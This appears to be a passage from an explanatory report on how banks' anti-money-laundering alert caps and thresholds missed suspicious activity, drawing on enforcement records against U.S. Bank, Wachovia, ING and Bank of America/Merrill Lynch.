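The old rules could still be useful as a challenger. HKMA's report describes a regional bank that has kept its existing monitoring running. One machine-learning model ranks the alerts, and another scores each customer from 0 to 1 on their overall activity. Staff can therefore compare high-scoring customers with those who triggered alerts. Google's data format would also support such a comparison. According to Google Cloud's *Lifecycle of a risk case*, it labels each initial alert as coming from Google's score, another automatic system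 or a person. A bank could check how many of the cases its staff raised by hand also scored above the model's threshold. The model did not choose those cases, though they are not a random sample.

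## U.S. Bank: alerts capped to fit the number of staff

U.S. Bank, the fifth-largest bank in the United States, ran below-threshold tests for about five years. In these tests, a large share of the alerts just under the bank's limits led to suspicious activity reports. The bank then stopped testing and kept the limits.

The evidence is unusually good for an enforcement case because the bank's parent company, U.S. Bancorp, agreed that the *Statement of Facts* from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York was true and accurate. The *Statement of Facts* quotes the memos and emails in which employees discussed the limits. The same office's *Complaint* (2018), the civil claim mentioned earlier, contains only allegations.

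### A fixed number of alerts

From 2004 the bank monitored payments with a commercial program called SearchSpace. Each month, one of its tools, Security Blanket, scored each transaction by how unusual it was for that customer, then added up the scores for each account or customer. The highest totals became alerts. On the vendor's recommendation, U.S. Bank fixed the number of alerts in advance rather than issuing one for every account above a certain score.

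When the number of alerts is fixed, the same behavior may get a review in one month and not in another. Suppose the limit is 500 alerts a month and an account scores 80. In a quiet month, 400 accounts score higher, so an investigator reviews this one. In a busy month, 600 score higher, so this one isn't reviewed.

The limit was 1,500 alerts a month in 2004. By 2009 the bank had cut it to 500, although the bank had grown. If the number of accounts had doubled in that time, the share that produced an alert would have fallen to a sixth of its 2004 level.

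In internal memos, the bank usually justified the cuts as a way to free investigators for its other tool, a set of 22 detection rules called Queries, which were more likely to find suspicious activity. That is a reasonable argument for moving staff between queues. But the bank also capped the six Queries that raised the most alerts, and the minutes of the meetings on Queries record no reason for those caps.

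Staff chose which alerts from several wire transfer Queries to investigate, a process the bank called "triage." In June 2013 these Queries flagged more than 57,000 customers, some of whom the bank may have counted twice. Investigators reviewed fewer than 100. If only 1% of the others deserved a report, the bank missed about 570 customers that month. According to the *Statement of Facts*, the bank had no written triage procedure until the OCC asked about it in April 2014.

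The 90-day rule, which stopped Queries from raising a second alert on an account within 90 days, also has a sensible purpose. A shop that deposits cash every week may trigger the same alert every week, and an investigator gains little from reviewing it each time. But unlike a cap, which holds back alerts on the accounts that look least suspicious, this rule held back alerts on accounts that had just raised one, including those the bank had just reported.

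A consultant later studied the effect on three Queries in 2013. The complaint puts the number of "productive" alerts that the rule suppressed at up to 6,000, and FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) at about 6,888. By comparison, Security Blanket produced 500 alerts a month, or 6,000 a year, in total. The number of missing reports was probably smaller, since one report can cover several alerts on the same account.

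### About 30 investigators

For much of this period U.S. Bank had 25 to 30 investigators. In 2012, when its assets exceeded $340 billion, it had 32 investigators according to prosecutors and 30 according to FinCEN. The bank paid them less than the market rate, and competitors hired them away.

Employees knew that staffing determined the limits. One wrote, no later than 2007, that the number of Query alerts they worked was "increasingly based solely on staffing levels" and called this a "risk item." In December 2009 the bank's anti-money-laundering officer sent the chief compliance officer figures projecting that the bank would file 47% more suspicious activity reports in 2009 than in 2007 and receive 123% more inquiries from law enforcement, with 15.6% more staff. He described the staff as "stretched dangerously thin" and asked for a meeting. He got no answer and wrote again in April 2010.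 Several months later, the bank hired two investigators.

The staff shortage also kept the bank from using subpoenas to find cases its filter had missed. In July 2010 employees proposed a database that would raise an alert for every subpoena and similar legal demand, about 340 a month. The anti-money-laundering officer replied that this was "not practical to take on UNTIL the staff is there to work them." A narrower plan, limited to grand jury subpoenas, did not proceed at the time.

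For years, U.S. Bank treated the size of its staff as fixed, although staffing was its own decision and the duty to report has no exception for a bank with too few people. The OCC's examiner repeatedly warned officials against fitting the monitoring to the staff. A cap is easier to justify if the number of investigators is in fact fixed, because no bank can read everything and investigators should then start with the highest scores. It could also serve as a stopgap while a bank hires.

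### The tests and their end

From at least 2007, investigators reviewed small monthly samples of alerts that fell outside the limits on some Queries by less than 10%. By October 2009 they had reviewed 47 of these alerts, and 17 had led to a suspicious activity report. That is 36%, although the officer's memo gives the rate as 26%.

The rates later rose. In November 2011 the employee who ran the tests reported that over the past year they had averaged between 30% and 80% for the four Queries tested. FinCEN gives an average of 50% for the same year. The two figures are compatible if the rate varied among Queries, and FinCEN's may be the average over all of them.

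By either figure the rate was very high. In FinCEN's later survey of 13 banks, investigators filed reports on 42% of the cases they opened, so U.S. Bank was finding about as much in alerts it normally ignored as other banks found in cases they had chosen to investigate. (The comparison is loose, because a case has usually passed an earlier check.)

Members of the bank's tuning committee, which set the limits, wanted to lower them but could not, because the bank had nobody to review the extra alerts. The bank stopped testing in April 2012.

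The minutes recorded a different reason, that a "majority" of the customers the tests had caught would eventually rise above the threshold and be reviewed anyway. The employee who came up with this argument admitted to the person who wrote the minutes that it was based on a small sample, in which fewer than half of the customers had risen above the threshold. The argument also left out the delay before a review, during which a launderer could keep using the account.

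The argument would have been weak even with a true majority. A cap fixes the number of accounts reviewed, so whenever one customer rises above the cutoff, another drops below it. If the bank waits, it misses different customers but leaves just as many alerts unread.

According to the *Statement of Facts*, the bank ended the tests mainly because they kept revealing reportable activity that it lacked the resources to address. The person who wrote the minutes deliberately left this reason out, partly because he knew the OCC could ask to see them.

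### A threshold that reproduced the cap

A new anti-money-laundering officer arrived in July 2012 and ordered an end to the limit on Security Blanket alerts. In February 2013 the bank replaced the fixed number in the settings with score thresholds, which staff had chosen to produce about 500 alerts a month. The monthly total then ranged from 380 to 610, and the bank did not later adjust the thresholds for risk. Most of the caps on Queries stayed until 2014.

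An examiner who looked only for a cap in the software would no longer have found one. The advantage of the new thresholds was that an account with a given score now got the same treatment in quiet and busy months. But the bank had still based the thresholds on its staffing, not on evidence about the activity below them. To tell whether a threshold reflects staffing or evidence, a validator has to ask how the bank set it.

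### What the bank had missed

In 2014, after learning of the caps, senior managers hired a consultant to measure their effect. Of 68 accounts that Queries had flagged in 2013 but that fell below the limits, the consultant found 26 (38%) to be "productive or potentially productive." The same was true of 21 of the 97 accounts below the Security Blanket limit (about 22%). If the samples were random, the 95% confidence intervals run from about 28% to 50% for Queries and from about 15% to 31% for Security Blanket. Even the lower ends of these ranges are far too high for a bank to be comfortable leaving the alerts unread.

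These percentages are not directly comparable with the results of the bank's own tests, because the consultant labeled activity "productive or potentially productive" when it could find no reasonable explanation for it, whereas the bank had counted reports filed. A full investigation might have cleared some of the accounts the consultant labeled this way.

The consultant also estimated that the bank would have filed 561 more reports if it had kept the Security Blanket limit at 1,000 between April 2006 and December 2008 instead of cutting it to 500. If that meant 500 extra alerts in each of the 33 months, about 3.4% of them would have led to a report. This gives some support to the bank's view that Security Blanket was the weaker tool, but it doesn't support the caps on Queries, which the consultant left out of this estimate.

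In October 2015 the bank accepted an OCC order to review its past activity for anything it had missed (a "look-back"). The review produced 24,179 additional alerts and led to 2,121 late reports on transactions worth about $719 million. FinCEN breaks the reports down by cause.

| Part of the look-back | Period within which activity fell | Late reports | Value of transactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert caps | July 2012 to June 2014 | 987 | Over $220 million |
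| Further review of Queries | September 2015 to February 2016 | 541 | Over $90 million |
| Western Union transfers | January to June 2014 | 431 | Over $12 million |
| High-risk customers and cash vault services | May 2014 to April 2015 | 162 | Over $380 million |

FinCEN attributes the 1,528 reports in the first two rows to the suppression of alerts. The Western Union reports came from the gap in coverage, not from the caps. In 2012 the bank handled 1.1 million Western Union transfers, about half for non-customers. Branch staff filled in referral forms for some of the suspicious transfers, but the anti-money-laundering department did not begin investigating those referrals until June 2013.

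About one look-back alert in 11 led to a report, compared with about one in two in the bank's tests. The gap is partly because the look-back also covered other subjects, and partly because some reports combine several alerts. The bank also drew its test samples from just under the limits, where suspicious activity was probably most common. Applying the 50% rate to all 24,179 alerts would have predicted about 12,000 reports. The tests justified lowering the limits but were a poor guide to how much the bank would find further below them.

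The total of 2,121 is also an incomplete count of what the bank missed, because each part of the look-back examined only six-month periods and the caps lasted at least five years. Simply multiplying it to cover the full period would be unreliable, because the bank's size, rules and limits all changed over that time.

### A customer the filter did catch

Some of the failures at U.S. Bank happened after an alert had reached a person. Scott Tucker ran an illegal payday lending business that took in more than $2 billion from 2008 to 2012, most of which passed through accounts at the bank. He hid his ownership behind companies nominally owned by Native American tribes.

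In April 2011 SearchSpace raised an alert on cash withdrawals from an account linked to Tucker's brother. An analyst sent the branch questions, but an employee there was "hesitant to contact this customer due to the valuable relationship." As the 30-day deadline approached, the analyst closed the alert before getting any answers and filed no report. After news stories about Tucker that September, an investigator concluded that he hid behind shell companies. The bank closed the tribal companies' accounts but filed no report until prosecutors sent a subpoena in November 2013. By then, according to *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against U.S. Bancorp*, another $176 million from the business had come in through other accounts.

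In the bank's records, the 2011 alert would look like a false alarm that a human had checked. A model trained on those records would learn to score similar alerts lower.

### A validation by the system's own manager

The OCC found in 2008 that the bank had not validated SearchSpace as the agency's 2000 bulletin advised. By 2010 the bank had completed a validation, but the person who did it was also mainly responsible for the system, and the OCC recommended an independent validation.

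Instead, as late as 2013, the SearchSpace manager wrote a regular "validation" himself and asked a colleague to sign it. He assured the colleague that by signing, the colleague was "not making any representation" that he was validating anything. The colleague read the document, decided it made sense and signed. The manager thought a regulator might one day make the bank hire outside auditors, at a cost of "tens of thousands" of dollars or more, but he told the colleague that "you are sufficient" until the bank was "forced to go there."

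The same manager also ran the below-threshold tests and wrote the minutes that misstated why they ended. So one employee operated the filter, measured its misses, recorded the decisions about it and certified that it worked, which falls well short of effective challenge. The manager had the expertise and his colleague had some independence, but the colleague did not examine the system, and neither could hire investigators.

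An outside validator might not have found much that the tuning committee didn't already know, because the committee had five years of test results. But an independent report would have been harder to keep from senior managers and the OCC, who did have the power to act on it.

### How the caps stayed hidden

During the OCC's reviews in 2008 and 2010, the bank gave it documents showing monthly targets for Security Blanket alerts, the numbers of Query alerts that staff were working, and the results of the below-threshold tests. But bank officials did not disclose that staffing had determined the limits, even when examiners asked how the bank managed its alerts. An examiner who saw a target of 500 could have assumed it was based on an analysis.

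The chief compliance officer, whom the 2018 documents do not name, gave employees instructions that led them not to volunteer information to regulators. When new compliance officers arrived in 2012, he told them that the OCC knew about the practices and had at least tacitly approved them. In 2013 the new officers prepared a presentation for the chief executive that warned of "manipulation of system output through use of alert caps." The chief compliance officer removed the references to caps and added favorable material. That year, the former anti-money-laundering officer described the program to another senior manager as "smoke and mirrors" meant to deceive the OCC.

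The concealment began to fail in February 2014, when the OCC assigned a new examiner who had worked at U.S. Bank. The examiner found signs that the bank was restricting its alerts and asked about them, but for several months staff gave incomplete answers. Then one of the new officers learned that the OCC had not known about the practices after all and went to the newly appointed chief risk officer, who had the bank hire outside lawyers in June.

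The chief executive and the OCC both depended on summaries from people with a reason to leave things out. Either could have discovered the omissions without much technical knowledge by asking for the latest below-threshold test results. They would have found a very high reporting rate or, after April 2012, that no tests were being run.

### The penalties

On February 15, 2018, prosecutors charged U.S. Bancorp with two felony violations of the Bank Secrecy Act and agreed to defer the case for two years. The company agreed to a $528 million penalty, made up of a $453 million forfeiture and a $75 million OCC fine. FinCEN set its own penalty at $185 million but accepted $70 million on top of the payments to prosecutors. The Federal Reserve (2018) took separate action the same day. Fox Business' *Feds hit ex-U.S. Bancorp exec with $450,000 money-laundering fine* puts the total settlement at $613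 million.

This sum covers both the caps and the failure to report Tucker, and prosecutors planned to recommend that the forfeited money go to his victims. The bank had meanwhile spent more than $200 million on improvements. By 2018 it had 228 anti-money-laundering employees whose work included investigating alerts, about seven times the number of investigators it had in 2012.

On March 4, 2020, FinCEN also fined Michael LaFontaine, the bank's former chief operational risk officer, $450,000 for failing to prevent the violations. FinCEN said that two subordinates had told him the caps made the system inadequate, that staff had warned him in memos about the workload, and that he had not done enough in response. According to *FinCEN Penalizes Compliance Officer for Anti-Money Laundering Failures*, an analysis by the law firm Steptoe, he admitted that he took part in the bank's violations and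 that the conduct showed recklessness or disregard.

A spokesman for LaFontaine told reporters that LaFontaine had overseen the anti-money-laundering program for only part of his time at the bank and had "worked hard every day to manage risk and ensure compliance." Steptoe called the action unprecedented, though in its analysis it also mentioned FinCEN's 2017 settlement with a former compliance chief at the money transmitter MoneyGram.

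A personal fine may do more than a corporate one to change such decisions. The bank's shareholders paid for the 2018 settlement, whereas an executive who might be personally liable has a reason to insist on more staff, or at least to put the request in writing. Personal liability could also make executives less willing to order tests whose results might later be used against them.

### Wachovia and ING

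FinCEN concluded that LaFontaine should have known about its 2010 penalty against Wachovia for limiting alerts in much the same way.

Wachovia held accounts that foreign banks and Mexican currency exchange houses used to move dollars. According to FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2010), Wachovia routinely adjusted its monitoring to keep alerts on foreign banks at around 300 a month, the number its staff could handle. FinCEN found little record that the bank had analyzed whether that number suited the risk. After the bank removed the caps in April 2009, monthly alerts from a supplementary system for these customers' wire transfers rose from as few as 80 to sometimes more than 500. In its *Consent Order for a Civil Money Penalty* (2010), the OCC also faulted the alert settings for "too much emphasis on staffing considerations".

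The count of 300 alerts understates the work, because a single alert on a foreign bank covered 1,400 transactions on average and up to 30,000. At that average, 300 alerts contained 420,000 transactions. An alert that large can reach an investigator without anyone having looked at most of its transactions, so even the share of alerts reviewed would have been misleading at Wachovia.

ING, a Dutch bank, also capped its alerts. In 2018 it paid €775 million to settle a criminal investigation of its business in the Netherlands between 2010 and 2016. The Netherlands Public Prosecution Service's *Investigation Houston* (2020), an English version of the statement of facts, describes a practice employees called "topping." For certain categories of alert, once the daily maximum was reached, the system stopped monitoring for that category until the next day. The maximum was three in several categories,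 and staff capacity largely determined these numbers. Someone added the comment "is being done already" to an internal recommendation to reduce the workload by topping off alerts.

With only three places a day, the ranking mattered a lot, and ING's was poor because it compared payments with an account's history in percentage terms and ignored their absolute size. In the prosecutors' example, a €10,000 payment from an account that usually moves €100 ranks above a €99 million payment from one that usually moves €1 million, because the first is 100 times the norm and the second is 99 times.

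| | U.S. Bank | Wachovia | ING |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit | 500 Security Blanket alerts a month by 2009, and caps on six of 22 Queries | About 300 alerts a month on foreign banks | As few as three alerts a day in some categories |
| Checks on what the limit held back | Tests from 2007 to April 2012 | Little record of any | No samples |
| Response to the findings | Parent company admitted the facts | Neither admitted nor denied them | Acknowledged serious shortcomings |
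| Payment | $613 million | $160 million | €775 million |

The payments also cover other failures, so they can't be used to rank the caps by seriousness. But €100 million of ING's settlement was specifically for understaffing. It recovered what the bank had saved on compliance staff, according to the Netherlands Public Prosecution Service's *ING pays 775 million due to serious shortcomings in money laundering prevention* (2018).

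ABN AMRO, another Dutch bank, settled a similar case for €480 million. Prosecutors had more visible evidence against it than against ING, whose caps prevented a backlog of alerts from forming. At various times, all four of ABN AMRO's business lines had large backlogs of customer reviews, according to the Netherlands Public Prosecution Service's *ABN AMRO pays EUR 480 million on account of serious shortcomings* (2021).

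The complaint against U.S. Bank cites the bank's own tests to show that officials knew it was failing to report suspicious activity, which helped make the violations willful. But a bank doesn't protect itself by not testing below its alert cutoff, as ING's case shows. ING admitted in an internal memo that it had watched only "the tip of the iceberg" for years without sampling the remaining alerts, and prosecutors used that admission against it. In US civil cases, too, willfulness includes recklessness and willful blindness. ING's system had not stored its results, so counting the misses would have meant reloading hundreds of millions of old transactions. Prosecutors instead described the number of violations as "very significant."

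## Bank of America and Merrill Lynch: a threshold left in place for years

U.S. Bank stopped its below-threshold tests when the results became awkward, but Bank of America and its brokerage, Merrill Lynch, kept testing. From at least April 2020, their samples showed that some of the alerts they never investigated would often have led to suspicious activity reports, but they left the threshold unchanged until December 2023.

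Most of what is public about the software comes from the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2026), the order against Merrill mentioned earlier. Merrill agreed to it without admitting the findings.

### From alert to case in the Event Processor

The Event Processor, the triage software from the furniture shop example, opened a case only when a group of related alerts scored 20 or more. It took in alerts, which the firms called events, from both employees and monitoring programs. After 13 months without a case, a group's oldest events were retired without investigation, and its younger events formed a new group.

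The SEC did not publish the scoring formula. This invented example assumes that each event is worth a fixed number of points, which are added to give the group's score. The customer is an import company with a Merrill account.

| Month | What happens | Points | Group's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2021 | Software flags $200,000 from a new overseas account | +8 | 8 |
| April 2021 | The company's financial adviser reports that it can't explain the money | +6 | 14 |
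| September 2021 | Software flags $150,000 sent to an unrelated company | +5 | 19 |
| February 2022 | The January 2021 event retires | −8 | 11 |
| March 2022 | Software flags a second large payment from overseas | +7 | 18 |

The four events are worth 26 points, but the group never scores more than 19 at any one time. If the second overseas payment had arrived in January 2022, while the first still counted, the group would have reached 26 and an investigator would have seen all four events. Retiring old events in some form is reasonable, because otherwise almost any long-standing customer would eventually reach 20, but it helps customers who spread their activity out.

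The adviser knew the client and found the money odd, but the April report still didn't reach an investigator. A real referral may have carried far more than six points, but the SEC confirms that employees' referrals went into the same groups as the software's alerts and faced the same threshold.

The retirement rule also complicates below-threshold testing. A group that scores 14 today may become a case next month, so a sample of waiting groups includes some that investigators will eventually see. To count true misses, a bank should sample events that have retired, or follow the waiting groups in its sample until they qualify or retire. Sampling the waiting groups is still useful because it shows how much suspicious activity the bank could have reported sooner.

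### What the firms knew from their samples

The firms regularly reviewed samples of groups that scored below 20 and estimated their SAR yield. According to the SEC, the estimates for certain groups were high throughout the period it examined, from April 2020 to September 2024, and were sometimes higher than the yields of groups that had reached the threshold.

The SEC did not publish the yields, the sample sizes or the number of missing reports, so outsiders cannot calculate the filter's recall. It said the unreported activity at Merrill involved hundreds of millions of dollars and included cash transactions that looked structured, large transfers in round amounts, and transfers to or from high-risk places. Some of the accounts belonged to people named in earlier suspicious activity reports or already reviewed by the firm. The firm therefore had a useful warning sign in its own files, and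 either the score gave it too little weight or other factors outweighed it.

The samples also mattered legally because the duty to report extends to activity that a firm only "has reason to suspect." The SEC concluded from the samples that Merrill had reason to suspect that certain groups would lead to reports. Merrill investigated groups above the threshold without knowing in advance which ones deserved a report, so it would have had difficulty objecting that the samples showed only how often groups below the threshold deserved one, not which ones did. A firm that considers a 10% chance of a report worth an investigation can hardly justify ignoring a 30% chance because the score was lower. Merrill settled, so no court ruled on the question.

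It is unclear why the firms waited, but staffing is a likely explanation. The OCC criticized Bank of America's thresholds and, in the same finding, faulted the bank for devoting too few resources to investigations. A lower threshold would have given investigators more cases. The public findings on Bank of America contain no direct evidence of this motive, unlike at U.S. Bank, where memos and emails showed that managers had fitted the limits to the number of investigators.

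### A ranking problem as well as a threshold problem

A threshold works only if the score puts items in roughly the right order. If groups scoring 12 lead to reports more often than groups scoring 22, any threshold low enough to include the former also lets in everything between them. Suppose a firm's groups in one year look like this:

| Kind of activity | Score | Groups | Share deserving a report | Reports |
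|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overseas transfers | 25 or more | 1,000 | 30% | 300 |
| Cash withdrawals | 20 to 24 | 1,000 | 5% | 50 |
| Other activity | 15 to 19 | 4,000 | 2% | 80 |
| Structured cash deposits | 10 to 14 | 1,000 | 20% | 200 |

With a threshold of 20, investigators review 2,000 groups and find 350 of the 630 that deserve a report. They never see the structured deposits, which have four times the yield of the cash withdrawals.

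| Change | Groups reviewed | Reports found | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,000 | 350 | 56% |
| Lower the threshold to 15 | 6,000 | 430 | 68% |
| Lower the threshold to 10 | 7,000 | 630 | 100% |
| Add 10 points to structured deposits | 3,000 | 550 | 87% |
| Add 10 points to structured deposits and take 10 from cash withdrawals | 2,000 | 500 | 79% |

Lowering the threshold to 15 triples the work and adds only 80 reports, because the structured deposits still score below it. Lowering it to 10 finds everything in this example but takes 7,000 reviews. Correcting the score for structured deposits gives a recall of 87% with fewer than half as many reviews. If the firm also scores the cash withdrawals lower, investigators find 150 more reports than before with no extra reviews. Separate thresholds for each kind of activity would have the same effect as changing the points.

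The SEC did not explain why some of the Event Processor's lower-scored groups had higher yields. One possibility is that a score that grows as events accumulate can rank several weak signs above a single strong one. Another is that somebody chose the points by judgment years earlier and nobody compared them with investigation results.

Reversals can also arise by chance. Suppose two kinds of group both have a true yield of 10%, and reviewers sample 30 of each. The lower-scored kind will show the higher yield about four times in ten. A firm that compares dozens of small samples will therefore see some reversals even if its score works well. Chance might explain why some of the firms' lower groups outperformed higher ones, but it doesn't easily explain why yields below the threshold stayed high in analyses over more than four years.

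A firm might also design its score to measure how serious the activity would be rather than how likely it is to lead to a report. Possible terrorist financing could then deserve 25 points even if most such alerts turn out to be innocent, and a low yield above the threshold would not be a fault. That would justify investigating some groups of alerts first, but not retiring the others without investigation, because the duty to report also covers less serious crimes.

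In December 2023 the firms lowered the threshold, reviewed groups that had fallen below the old one and filed numerous late reports. The SEC counted this in Merrill's favor. It did not publish the new threshold or mention any change to how the Event Processor calculated its scores. If the scores stayed the same, the firms would have had more groups to review but would still have missed any high-yield groups that scored far below the new threshold.

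### What the OCC ordered in December 2024

A year after the threshold changed, the OCC's *Consent Order* of December 23, 2024 addressed the same weakness at the bank. The OCC found a "systemic failure" to ensure that the monitoring system had appropriate thresholds for deciding when alerts should lead to a case. It also found violations of the reporting rules and an uncorrected problem with customer due diligence. Bloomberg Law's *BofA Reaches Anti-Money-Laundering Consent Agreement With OCC* (2024) reported that the bank neither admitted nor denied the findings and paid no penalty at that stage.

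The order goes further on testing than any of the general rules described earlier. The bank must have a documented method for setting and adjusting its thresholds, including when it launches a product, and must test them periodically. Someone independent must also periodically validate the data, models, rules and thresholds. This validation must check that the system captures all the transactions it is meant to cover and can detect suspicious activity.

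After each validation, the bank must report in writing to its board on "all instances" in which a faulty model, threshold or data feed kept potentially suspicious activity from further review. The report must include the corrections and the tests that confirm they worked. The bank can't list such failures without examining some of the activity the filter discarded, though the OCC did not prescribe a sampling method or a minimum recall.

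Bank of America was already taking samples, so an instruction to do so would have changed little. The duty to report to the board is more useful. Directors who receive a written finding that a threshold is missing reportable activity, with a space for the correction, will find it harder to leave the threshold unchanged for another three years.

The bank also had to hire outside consultants, subject to the OCC's approval. One reviews the whole compliance program, and another judges whether the bank's monitoring fixes are working and whether its thresholds and scenarios suit its risks. A look-back follows, with a separate one for negotiable instruments, such as checks. Consultants must send their reports, including drafts, directly to the OCC's examiner. The examiner could therefore compare drafts with final versions and spot omissions like those in the presentation for U.S. Bank's chief executive.

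The consultant must base the look-back's scope on the validation's findings. If the validators notice only that the threshold was too high, the look-back may cover groups that scored just under 20 and leave out high-yield groups that scored 8. The validators need to examine the ranking before anyone decides which old alerts to reopen.

The consultants must also list the cases in which they recommended a suspicious activity report and the bank declined to file one, with the bank's reasons. In its ordinary work, the bank must also record the key facts behind every decision not to file. FinCEN has since clarified that banks in general need not keep such records, but Bank of America agreed to do so in its order.

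For guidance on validation, the OCC referred the bank to the 2011 model guidance, the 2021 statement on anti-money-laundering systems and the OCC's handbook on model risk. The agencies withdrew all three in April 2026, but the bank must still test its thresholds because the main duties are written into the order itself. Bank of America now has a firmer obligation to test its alert filter than a competitor that is not under such an order.

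### Why Merrill answered for its parent's software

In June 2026 the SEC censured Merrill and fined it $7.5 million for anti-money-laundering lapses. *SEC fines BofA's Merrill Lynch $7.5M over AML lapses* (Place, 2026) traces the lapses to a shortcoming in Bank of America's monitoring software. Merrill still had to pay because it has its own duty to report.

FinCEN's rules require each brokerage to report suspicious transactions made by, at or through it. SEC Rule 17a-8 makes compliance with those rules a duty under securities law as well. Merrill used its parent's program to help meet this duty, but the SEC found that Merrill "retained all responsibility" for compliance.

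Without this principle, a financial group could run its filter in one company and hold the accounts in another, and neither would be fully answerable for what the filter missed. The principle also lets each regulator act against the company it supervises. The OCC supervises the national bank and the SEC the brokerage, so a single threshold led to findings against both companies.

Holding Merrill responsible for its parent's threshold is less unfair than it may seem, because Merrill had reviewed the sampling results itself. A subsidiary may have little power to change its parent's settings, but even if the bank had refused to lower the threshold for the whole corporate group, Merrill could have had someone investigate the high-yield groups involving its own accounts.

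A brokerage that never sees such results would need test results for its own customers, because a sample from the whole group might contain few of them. If 5% of the discarded items came from the brokerage, a random sample of 300 would include about 15. Even if reviewers found nothing in those 15, the brokerage's miss rate could be as high as 18% at the usual 95% confidence level. The brokerage should ask for a separate sample, or at least results broken down by company.

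This was Merrill's third settlement with the SEC over missing suspicious activity reports in less than nine years. The second, in July 2023, was part of a combined $12 million in penalties from the SEC and the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the brokerage industry's self-regulator. InvestmentNews' *Merrill Lynch, BofA's brokerage arm, hit with $7.5M SEC fine* reports that Merrill had failed to apply the correct reporting threshold for more than a decade. The firms changed the Event Processor's threshold five months after that second settlement, when they had had the sampling results for more than three years.

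The SEC called Merrill's violation willful. Under the standard it applied, a firm acts willfully if it knows what it is doing, even if it doesn't know that it is breaking a rule. The SEC therefore did not have to prove that anyone at Merrill meant to hide suspicious activity.

### The October 2026 penalties

Four months later, the bank itself received far larger penalties. In FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2026), the bank admitted the facts and violations, which it had not done in 2024. It also admitted willfulness, but under the civil standard applied to U.S. Bank, which requires only recklessness, rather than under the SEC's standard.

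| Date | Action | What it concerned | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 23, 2024 | OCC against Bank of America | Unsuitable thresholds for opening cases, among other failings | None |
| June 29, 2026 | SEC against Merrill Lynch | Groups scoring under 20 that nobody investigated | $7.5 million |
| October 13, 2026 | OCC against Bank of America | A deficient compliance program, late reports and wires with inaccurate names | $750 million |
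| October 13, 2026 | FinCEN against Bank of America | A deficient program, poor checks on foreign banks' accounts and missing reports | $1.2 billion, including credit for the OCC's $750 million |

FinCEN credited the OCC's $750 million penalty toward its own $1.2 billion penalty, so only $450 million of the latter was additional. *Bank of America Hit With Over $1.96 Billion in AML and Sanctions* (2026) counts the $750 million twice. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *U.S. Treasury Announces Record Enforcement Actions Against Bank of America* gives a total of more than $1.21 billion. The amount above $1.2 billion is an $11.66 million settlement with the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which enforces US sanctions, according to TRACE International's *A Treasury Enforcement Action Echoes the Administration's Anti-Corruption Priorities*. OFAC's case concerned sanctions filters, not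 the Event Processor, but it included a similar complaint, that poorly calibrated alerts had let people on the sanctions list make payments and withdraw money.

It is unclear how much of the $1.2 billion was for the threshold. *OCC Hits Bank of America With Record $750 Million Penalty* (2026), a news account of the OCC's announcement, does not mention the Event Processor or a score of 20. It reports the OCC's finding that the bank knew for years it was failing to pass potentially suspicious activity to investigators and did not correct this. That closely matches what the SEC found about the sampling, so the threshold was very likely one of the main grounds.

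The threshold can't have been the only failing. The OCC also found that key staff lacked training, that auditors had overlooked long-standing problems, and that a "systemic gap" in monitoring had let through possible laundering disguised as trade. That gap sounds like a failure of coverage, which no threshold would fix. FinCEN's case covers 90 months, from January 2018 to July 2025, while the SEC documented the unchanged threshold for about 44 of them. No published figures show how much of the penalty was for each failing, or how much of the more than $5 billion in suspicious transactions that the bank failed to report on time was in groups scoring under 20.

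The OCC also found that the bank was still failing to escalate suspicious activity more than a year after the 2024 order, and at least two years after the bank lowered the Event Processor's threshold in 2023. Lowering the threshold therefore did not solve the bank's problem. The continued failures would fit a ranking that was still wrong, but they would also fit a new threshold that was still too high, or a shortage of investigators.

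Akiva reports in *Major U.S. Bank Hit With $1.21 Billion In Penalties* that Treasury also found the bank often learned of suspicious activity from law enforcement inquiries or other institutions' warnings rather than from its own systems. This suggests that recall was poor. Such inquiries also provide a ready-made test of a filter. For each customer named in one, the bank could check whether the Event Processor had formed a group, what the group had scored and whether its events had retired. The customers would not be a random sample, but if many had scored between 5 and 10, the bank would know that lowering the threshold from 20 to 15 was not enough.

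FinCEN's order requires the bank to work with a third party on a look-back to find and report suspicious transactions that went undetected. The bank must also undergo an independent review of its suspicious activity monitoring, due diligence and data governance, including how data reach its systems. The OCC's 2024 order remains in force.

### The bank's response

The Wealth Advisor reports that after the 2024 order, a spokesperson told reporters that the bank's work so far "positions us well to implement the requirements." Akiva reports that in October 2026 the bank told CNBC it had invested billions in compliance and was "far along" in fixing the problems. Spokesperson Christa Robinson added that "we are responsible for getting it right." The bank expected the penalties to reduce its third-quarter earnings by about 17 cents a share and said its expenses already included the cost of the repairs.

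The OCC viewed the bank's progress much less favorably, finding that after agreeing to the 2024 order the bank had completed few of the significant steps needed for an effective program. Both accounts could be accurate if the bank has spent heavily on unfinished work, or if much of the progress is recent. Spending alone is weak evidence of progress, since the firms were already paying for sampling while they ignored its results. The yield of retired groups before and after the repairs would be better evidence, but neither the bank nor its regulators have published it.

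Investors have since filed a class action alleging that the bank misled shareholders about its anti-money-laundering compliance (Romero, 2026, *Lawsuit claims Bank of America buried $5B in suspicious transactions*). That claim is separate from the regulators' findings, and the bank's admissions to FinCEN do not establish what it told investors.

Law360's *BofA's $1.2B AML Fine Shows Perils Of Tech Overreliance* reports that compliance officers at other institutions are on alert about the dangers of lacking empowered investigators and proper oversight of monitoring technology. The point about empowerment fits the Event Processor better than the word "overreliance" does, because Merrill and the bank's own samples had shown them for years where the software was wrong. They had no person or rule that could turn a bad test result into a new threshold.

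## Community Federal Savings Bank: software that closed alerts by itself

At Merrill Lynch, low-scoring alerts waited more than a year before they were retired. Community Federal Savings Bank, a small lender in Queens, New York, used software that closed alerts outright, including some that people should have reviewed. The bank agreed to a consent order with the OCC on April 24, 2026, without admitting or denying the findings. The OCC (2026) announced the order on May 21.

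Community Federal had only about $866 million in assets at the end of 2025, but it handles payments for much better-known companies. It is a sponsor bank, meaning financial technology companies use its accounts and payment network access to serve their own customers. American Banker's *Sponsor bank for Wise, Crypto.com told to fix AML program* reports that the bank provides US dollar accounts for the money-transfer company Wise and issues a prepaid card for the cryptocurrency company Crypto.com. The OCC wrote that its concerns were largely unrelated to customers dealing in digital assets.

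### What the OCC found

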